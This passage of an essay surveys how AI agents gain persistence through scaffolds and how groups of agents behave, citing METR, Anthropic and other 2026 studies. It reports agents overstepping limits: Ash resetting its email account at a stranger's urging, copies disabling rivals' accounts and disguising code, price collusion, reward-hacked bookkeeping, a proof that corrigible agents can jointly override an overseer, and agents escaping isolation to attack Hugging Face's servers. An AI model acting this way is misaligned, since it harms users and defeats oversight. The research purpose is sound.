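A market of trading agents is about the loosest arrangement that could bring the three properties together. A single language model inside a scaffold is a much tighter one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming tools, have this form. The model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next, so part of what makes the combination an agent must come from the scaffold. The size of that part matters because people can read, edit or delete a scaffold's files much more easily than habits that a model acquired in training.

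### One week of bookkeeping

Suppose the owner of a print shop wants an AI agent to match March's bank statement with the shop's invoices. On Monday morning she writes the job into a file: match every payment to an invoice, ask about anything unclear, pay nothing, and finish by five on Friday. The scaffold then repeats a short cycle:

1. It assembles a prompt from its general instructions, the goal file, the notes so far and a list of tools.
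2. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with text. The reply may include a request to use a tool, such as opening the bank statement.
3. It runs the tool.
4. It adds the result to the record.
5. It checks the stopping rule, and if no condition for stopping holds, it goes back to the beginning with a longer record.

On Tuesday the model finds a payment of $1,240 to a paper supplier and no invoice for it. It writes an email to the supplier and a note that it is waiting for an answer, and the call ends. The model itself keeps no record of the supplier, and a second later the same network may be translating a letter for someone else. Half an hour later a timer in the scaffold starts another call. The note is in the prompt, so the model checks the inbox, finds nothing and stops. The invoice arrives on Thursday, and on the next call the model uses the note to match it to the payment.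 By Friday afternoon the timer has gone off about 200 times.

The objective lasts all week, even though each call may last only seconds or minutes, because it is stored in the files. The owner could confirm this by editing them. If she changes "March" to "April" on Wednesday night, the next call starts on April. If she deletes the goal file and the notes, the next call has nothing to work on. If she switches to another company's model but keeps the files, the new model continues the same job, perhaps with more or less skill.

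The scaffold's record-keeping and stopping rule need more care than they seem to. A model can read only so much text at once, so the scaffold has to shorten a long record, usually by having the model summarize it. The summary can leave out an instruction that the owner gave in conversation but never put in the goal file. The stopping rule keeps the task bounded in Drexler's sense. Without one, the agent may keep looking for discrepancies in accounts it finished days ago.

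| | What the model's training supplies | What the scaffold supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | Breaking a job into steps, choosing the next step, noticing mistakes | Repeated calls, tools that carry out each step, a place to keep the plan |
| **Strategic awareness** | General knowledge of people, institutions and what money or access makes possible | Facts about this situation, such as whose accounts these are and what happened yesterday |
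| **Persistence** | A tendency to carry on with unfinished work that appears in the prompt | The goal file, the notes, the timer and the stopping rule |

A scaffold's seemingly small contribution to strategic awareness has a large effect. A model may be able to describe accurately what someone could do with a company's bank password. Like the translator's knowledge in Drexler's example, that information goes unused until software supplies a password and prompts the model for the next step.

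### Why the loop was not enough in 2023

AutoGPT, an open-source program that became famous in the spring of 2023, already had most of the parts that a scaffold contributes to an agent. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly called GPT-4 to make plans, search the web, run code and save notes. It rarely finished long tasks. It repeated searches, or switched to side tasks and did not return to the main one.

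A little arithmetic shows why a sound loop could fail so badly. If a job takes *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, then the chance of success is

*p*ⁿ.

If a model completes each step of a task with independent probability *p*, it completes 100 steps in a row with probability *p*^100. That is 0.6 percent when *p* = 0.95 and about 90 percent when *p* = 0.999. The formula underestimates the success rate of a model that notices its own errors and goes back, but that ability also belongs to the model, not the software around it. So a modest improvement in the model can turn a loop that rarely finishes a long task into a working agent.

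Developers have since trained models to act over many steps, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and says it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

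### Keeping the model and changing the scaffold

If agency came mostly from the software, a better scaffold should make the same model much more capable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for this effect in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compares the two commercial scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones, ReAct and Triframe.

ReAct is nearly the bare cycle from the bookkeeping example, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe calls the model several times before every action, once for strategic advice and then to propose actions and rate them. It carries out the action with the highest rating. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helpers to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds,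 including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each has also been tuned by its maker for that company's own models.

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in two others, Triframe and Codex. It recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the data to check whether the differences could be due to chance. If two scaffolds are equally good, each should come out ahead in about half of the resamples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of them, which is nearly a tie. Codex, the simpler commercial loop, beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as much text to work with, the result barely changed. Tests in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements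 from the commercial scaffolds either.

This is good evidence that refining the loop adds little, but it doesn't measure what the loop itself adds, because every scaffold in the comparison had one. A model that can't run code or see the results would fail nearly all of these tasks, however well it could describe a solution. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the commercial products, which are designed for a person to check in from time to time. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond.

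The effect of a scaffold also depends partly on the model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR also thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a model related to GPT-5, might be much better at using the Codex scaffold, but doubts that this would more than double the result.

### Keeping the scaffold and changing the model

The results of these tests are time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which one can write as

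P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *h* at 5 hours and *k* at 1, the model would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and 20 percent of those that take 20 hours.

A five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and a scaffold could keep even a weak model running for a year. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not make a thousand-hour task, because in the long tasks METR has in mind, each fix reveals a problem that can be understood only in light of earlier attempts.

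The horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra, horizons on software tasks had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that they found some capabilities still improving exponentially. In February METR was still making most of its measurements with ReAct and Triframe, so most of the growth up to then must have come from the models rather than from better scaffolds.

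The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this kind of uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

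A more serious doubt is whether the horizons carry over to work without a clear right answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on models' performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI models and judged none of them useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

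Gaining power is mostly this messier work. Taking over a company, for example, depends on judging people and waiting for the right moment, and no program can check whether each step is right. So the horizons probably overstate how long a model could keep such a plan on course. Some of the gap may be due to the scaffold, though. METR points out that real jobs draw on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, which its tasks deliberately leave out, and a well-kept memory file could supply some of that context.

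### Agents left running for two weeks

METR's tasks end when the agent submits an answer. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment that was closer to the bookkeeping week. Its agents ran day and night on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

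The scaffold, OpenClaw, inserts files with the agent's personality, operating instructions and user information into every prompt. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Every 30 minutes, a "heartbeat" calls the model and prompts it to work through a checklist. The agent can also schedule jobs for set times. This gives it the means to pursue a project for weeks, because it can write the next steps into its checklist and be prompted to work on them at the next heartbeat.

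The agents seldom scheduled anything unless their owners told them to. They usually asked for detailed instructions instead, even when an owner had told one of them, Ash, to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, which may explain part of this. Still, persistence was available and the models mostly didn't use it, which counts against the idea that a scaffold turns any capable model into an agent with projects of its own.

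The problem with stopping rules described in the bookkeeping example also occurred in practice. An agent told to check email and reply when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. The researchers first had it devise a way to track its replies, then limited it to unread messages. The cause was a missing instruction, though an observer might have thought the agent was obsessed.

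Ash's case is more troubling. A researcher who was not its owner asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under further pressure, it described resetting its whole email account as a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and then did it. Ash lost access to its mail, and there was no reliable check that the secret was gone. The researcher's messages determined what Ash did, even though the owner's files were in the prompt throughout.

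Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often they occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A different personality file might have produced a bolder agent, like MJ Rathbun.

### The case for goals in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a "language agent" as a model whose scaffold keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in plain-language files. They think such agents are much safer than agents that get their goals from reinforcement learning alone, because people can inspect the files. Their main example comes from a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent spent a day campaigning for local office because its files gave it that goal.

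They argue that this design avoids three familiar difficulties. The first is rewarding the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. They could simply tell a language agent to put red bricks on blue ones. The second is learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use, but a language model understands that a key is only for opening something. The third is that the reasons for a neural network's actions are hard to read, whereas anyone can read a language agent's files.

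Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Carlsmith's last four premises. Given that artificial general intelligence exists, his figures for them multiply to

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

They think language agents should greatly reduce the first and third factors, because such agents are easier to align and to catch, and moderately reduce the second. If "greatly" means by a factor of ten and "moderately" means by half, the product falls to about 0.0005. If "greatly" means by half and "moderately" means by a quarter, it falls to about 0.019. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on these values, which they offer as illustrations.

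Kirk-Giannini has since stressed that the argument is about losing control of AI systems and does not cover misuse. An agent that faithfully follows a plain-language file is useful to anyone who writes the file, including someone who intends misuse.

### When the file is not what drives the agent

The argument assumes that the agent pursues its written goal. Ash's behaviour is one reason to doubt this, because a persistent stranger could sway it without a sophisticated attack. A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked why it did not discuss attacks on the underlying model, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had thought that a similar design needed defences against them that took substantial resources.

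A deeper problem is that developers now use reinforcement learning on language models themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had recommended language agents in place of agents trained that way. The model itself can therefore learn to earn its reward without doing the task, as in the case of the flipped Lego brick. If the bookkeeping model were trained on thousands of practice accounts and rewarded for leaving no payment unmatched, it might learn to file the unexplained $1,240 under "miscellaneous". The goal file would still contain the right instruction, but the agent would not be following it. METR routinely searches its test runs for this kind of cheating and has people review the suspicious ones.

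Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a model that develops its own goals. They replied that the model would not know that its answers were driving an agent, so it would have no reason to slant them. But OpenClaw's files give the model this information on every call. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that a model whose network does not change during use could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could see them. This is a better argument, but it depends on someone reading the notes, and MJ Rathbun's operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file.

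An inclination from training can also persist without the memory, because every call uses the same network. If the bookkeeping model has learned to hide discrepancies, it will hide them on Monday and again on Friday, and its notes may never mention the habit. One proposed safeguard is to act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan, but the copies would probably share the habit. Having a different model do the checking, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest, seems more promising.

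There is still little evidence that training has given models lasting aims of this kind. METR noticed a minor example when Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, followed its own four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR guessed that the model had a strong drive to check items off a list. Anthropic's four hacking incidents were much more serious, but in those the models kept to the testers' goal and went wrong in how they pursued it. These cases support a limited version of the objection, that training affects how an agent pursues a written goal in ways the writer may not have foreseen.

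### An experiment that would settle it

An agent's lasting objective and power to act come mainly from the scaffold, while its ability to plan well and any understanding of power in its plans come mainly from the model. It is still uncertain whether a model needs special training to keep a project going for weeks, and whether that training leaves it with aims that aren't written in any of the scaffold's files.

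An experiment could test this by training two copies of the same network, one only to answer questions and the other also to complete long tasks. Each copy would then do the same week of bookkeeping in three settings: a single call, a bare loop with tools and notes, and a full scaffold with a goal file and a timer. If the question-answering copy did nearly as well as the other in the full scaffold, most of its agency would come from the software, and controls on files, tools and timers could remove most of that agency. If it lost track of the task, as AutoGPT did, training would be the more important place to intervene.

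On the Wednesday, the experimenters would change the goal in some runs and erase the goal and notes in others, while leaving the timer on. An agent whose objective is in the file should switch to the new goal in the first case and do nothing in the second. If the copy with the extra training kept returning to something nobody had assigned it, such as collecting passwords, and the other copy did not, that would be strong evidence that the training had added an aim. Some developers publish versions of their models from before the extra training, so outside researchers could run a small version of the experiment without a leading company's help.

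## What experiments show when models are combined

A scaffold can keep one model working on a task for a week. Connecting several models raises the questions of whether the group can do more than its members and whether it behaves as well as they do. These questions are easy to confuse, but capability and behavior might change independently, so a group might behave much worse than its members even if it is no more capable than they are.

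### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of agents' ability on work that is easy to divide. Researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on a section of code the researchers chose.

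A group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents running the same model found 21. A group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41, so the choice of model mattered greatly.

The comparison of 266 with 21 flatters the group, which used 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure a model's text) while the independent agents used 6.5 million. At their rate, 27 million tokens would have produced about

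21 × 27 / 6.5 ≈ 87

vulnerabilities. The group could also look anywhere, and roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories to which the independent agents had to keep. Within those directories, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from a larger budget and the freedom to choose where to search.

Still, the group did more than extend the same search. Its agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialization will eventually beat uncoordinated searching.

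Tokens measure cost, but a well-funded attacker may care more about the total. Anderson argues that coordination probably helps more in a real attack than it did in this search. Many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds one type of flaw can prompt the others to check their own sections for it. This is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment didn't measure it.

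### Which tasks gain from a team

Most work is harder to divide than a search for flaws. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind of team, the members worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second kind, a coordinator directed the other members, in the third, the members debated as equals, and the fourth combined coordination with debate. Single agents got more rounds of work to make up for the teams' extra members.

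| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study different sources at the same time and a coordinator can combine the results, as in Tomašev and colleagues' pipeline. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but every agent could already see the inventory, and only the last agent did anything necessary.

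The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, but that number depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks in a set. Better models pass that threshold on more kinds of work, which weakens the case for expecting general ability to appear first in a group of specialized systems. But people also give better models harder jobs, where a team may still help. The threshold is at best a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it.

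Other comparisons that control for computing power mostly favour the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. The single agents matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that take several steps to answer, except when they made poor use of the text they were given. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing power only tied with the single agent. Large teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

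### Getting knowledge to the decision

Strategic awareness depends on knowledge reaching the planner. Anthropic's experiments include a good test of how well knowledge spreads within a group, although it used ordinary decisions such as whom to hire.

In one experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options and voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts the others lacked, and together these private facts showed which option was better. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases. Groups running the other models tended to settle on the facts everyone already knew, and chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of cases, which is worse than chance.

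Dividing knowledge among components made it harder for the weaker models to use. The best model had already overcome most of this obstacle through discussion, without a purpose-built coordinator, so the weaker models' results give only limited support for separating the three properties.

Building something together was harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but these often conflicted and most never became part of the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by each working mostly in their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

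Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had shown by 2024, in work that Shen and colleagues cite, that combinations of individually safe models can do harmful tasks that the same models fail at alone. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5 percent of a set of hazardous tasks by itself, but 61.2 percent when it worked under a more permissive model. A group's ability to do harm therefore depends partly on what its members are willing to do, which can change when they work together.

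### The consultancy and the software team

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether a model's good behaviour carries over to a group of agents when nobody is trying to misuse the group. They built two kinds of "AI organization" and compared each with a single agent running the same model.

The first was a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Its ten scenarios came from cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies, so each had a profitable but harmful solution that real businesses had found tempting. The scenarios included selling painkillers, cutting hospital costs and shrinking a workforce. The second was a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code. The team had two tasks. One was to recommend the news articles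 that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories were more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Every result received a business score and an ethics score, each between 0 and 1. In the software tasks, these were simple measurements, such as the percentage of sepsis cases missed. A language model graded the consultancy's proposals. The business rubric came from consulting competitions, and the ethics rubric was adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published standards for its models.

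With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics on average. The clearest example is a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans and mentioned that poorer customers, who often refinanced or paid late, were the most profitable. A single agent refused to target them and proposed financial health programmes instead. Shen and colleagues give it 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organization scored 0.8 and 0.35. Its plan picked out low-income postcodes, offered automatic refinancing to keep people in debt for longer, and included paperwork to defend the bank against regulators. (The lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending in the case behind this scenario.)

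The bank got roughly what it had asked for, so the plan was misaligned by the developer's standards rather than the client's. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the organization had a secret aim.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this accounts for only about 22 percent of the difference. Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from organizations. Their ratings support the result, with average ethics scores of 0.38 for organizations and 0.72 for single agents. The gap is somewhat smaller than in the language model's ratings, which averaged 0.42 and 0.85.

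### How the objections got lost

The transcripts suggest that dividing the task was a large part of the cause. A single agent saw the whole request and always considered the ethics explicitly. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles also raised concerns, but agents assigned only to project revenue or search the web usually did their part without considering what the proposal was for. If a manager left an ethical limit out of a subtask, the agent assigned to it tended to ignore that limit.

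Raising a concern often achieved little. Some agents ignored emails that objected to the plan and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. Others added a caveat to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. In one run of the news task, a programmer agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the programmer's strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

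Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in various hierarchies and networks, and found that the shape of the organization had only small effects. The proposals did get worse when more agents were told to ignore ethics. Adding reviewers was not enough to close the gap.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a follow-up, the agents kept so strictly to their roles that nobody took responsibility for the safety of the whole system. The paper suggests a different remedy, which is to make agents aware of the system's safety goals and give them authority to pursue those goals. This could restore the behaviour people expect from a single aligned agent.

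This complicates the case for Drexler's approach, because the narrow tasks that were supposed to make components safe here prevented them from noticing or stopping a harmful plan. Letting every component see all of the work and intervene might fix that, but it would make the components less narrow. One could instead give only a separate monitor the wider view and the power to stop the work, but it would need more authority than the reviewers in these organizations had.

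### How general the gap is

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. To separate a general improvement from an improvement in teamwork, they fitted the equation

score = *a* + β₁*T* + β₂*N* + β₃*TN*,

where *T* is 1 for an organization and 0 for a single agent, *N* is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one, and *a* is the starting level for the task. The organization's gap is β₁ with the older model and β₁ + β₃ with the newer one. For ethics in the consultancy, β₁ was −0.483 and β₃ was +0.438, which leaves −0.045.

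| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two settings, so better training or testing of individual models may sometimes be enough. It didn't shrink at all in the news task, but β₂ there was +0.213, so an organization of newer models still behaved better than a single older model. In the scenarios about a car plant and an election, organizations running Opus 4.5 occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages don't show.

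Models from OpenAI showed no general gap between working alone and working in a group. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and agents running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an independent attempt to produce the effect, describes several scenarios in which it didn't appear. For example, the models stayed cautious when a scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie. The evidence supports testing groups separately from their members, but it doesn't show that a group is usually worse than its members.

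Groups of agents can also go wrong without dividing a task. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of individually aligned agents and found that pressure to conform could push them into misaligned states that then remained stable. A study described by City St George's, a London university, found that behaviour can also change qualitatively with the size of the group, so testing a group of one size may not predict how a group of another size behaves. In that study, "misalignment" means only that the group settles on something different from what its members prefer individually, which need not be harmful.

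Copies of one model can also coordinate without any pressure, because they tend to make the same choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit, colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The pricing algorithms at German petrol stations probably did something similar.

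### Three agents with conflicting orders

In another experiment by Anthropic, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew the others existed. Researchers observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model they tested.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as someone else's. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, often after the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. In many of the peaceful episodes, the agents removed their malicious code, apologized and asked for a person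 to step in.

This is power-seeking on a very small scale. An agent does not need control over other users' accounts to translate a program, but control helps if those users keep undoing the translation. An agent alone on the machine would have had nobody to lock out, so a test of one copy might have shown only that it could program competently.

More capable agents were not always more peaceful. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked out their rivals before negotiating. In several episodes, agents running Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers accepted the result. This was more peaceful than sabotage, but the losers abandoned their users' instructions to follow a rule the agents had invented.

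The researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting orders, so the results don't measure how often agents would come into conflict in ordinary use. But Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment.

### Why agents that wait alone may act together

A corrigible agent allows people to oversee it, modify it and switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible.

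They start with one agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if

*U*(wait) ≥ max{*U*(act), *U*(off)},

where *U* is the value the agent expects. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If a person who knows the true value will block the action when it is bad, waiting is worth 5. The agent waits because it is uncertain and the person has useful information.

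People make mistakes, which reduces the value of waiting. Agrawal and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and use β for how erratically the person chooses. The agent is corrigible when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

When σ and β are both 1, it waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide for itself.

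Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other agent's campaign to be worth −0.48 if that one runs alone. If both run, they split the budget, so the result is 40 percent of the first campaign's value plus 60 percent of the second's. Acting means launching a campaign and overriding the manager's switch. The table gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

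| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers waiting if agent 1 is off. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Agent 2 then also does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Once both are acting, neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one in which neither agent randomizes.

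Neither agent treats escaping control as an end in itself. If one agent waits while the other acts, the manager can run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The waiting agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

Corrigibility carries over from single agents to a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it cannot change which one is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but even a small interaction between the actions' values can break corrigibility. For example, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits, because that is below the limit of 0.5. If doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, the other agent's action raises the value to 0.55, and the first agent stops waiting.

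The advertising example is fragile because each agent initially prefers waiting by only 0.01. It also depends on the manager making mistakes, since waiting could never be worse than acting if the manager always chose the best available option. Still, Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining values, so the problem is not limited to advertising budgets.

An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example with higher stakes, in which two countries' AI systems detect a cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues assign each system a value of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so mutual suspicion can lead both to act and leave both worse off, even though each would have deferred to its government if it were alone.

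The main model has two agents that choose at the same time, share one overseer and cannot communicate. Communication might let them agree to wait, just as the agents with conflicting orders sometimes agreed to a truce, but it would also let them mislead each other.

### Stakes, time and different developers

Nobody lost money or a home because of the consultancy's loan plan. In a real bank, a lawyer might have stopped the plan, or a manager might have approved it for the profit. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, as the cautious models in Strange Loop Canon's failed scenarios may have done. The lack of real stakes could therefore make the measured gap too large or too small.

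The experiments were also short. Some agents started and settled a fight within four hours, but such a short run reveals little about what a group would do after months of accumulating files, habits and access. Shapira and colleagues, whose experiment lasted two weeks, note that there is little evidence about agents that operate continuously among real people and can change their own surroundings.

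The most important limitation for a market of AI services is that the groups Anthropic studied contained only Claude models, and Shen and colleagues built each of their organizations around a single model. Agents from different companies should share fewer faults, so one bad decision would be less likely to spread to all of them. They might also find it harder to recognize each other's intentions or agree on a truce. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a real target, but its agents also came from one developer.

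## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by cooperating agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a test at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated, but they found a way to write to one another and worked together without being told to. Within three days, hundreds of them were breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

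### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a hidden string of text. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. In July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with enough budget to run for many days. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

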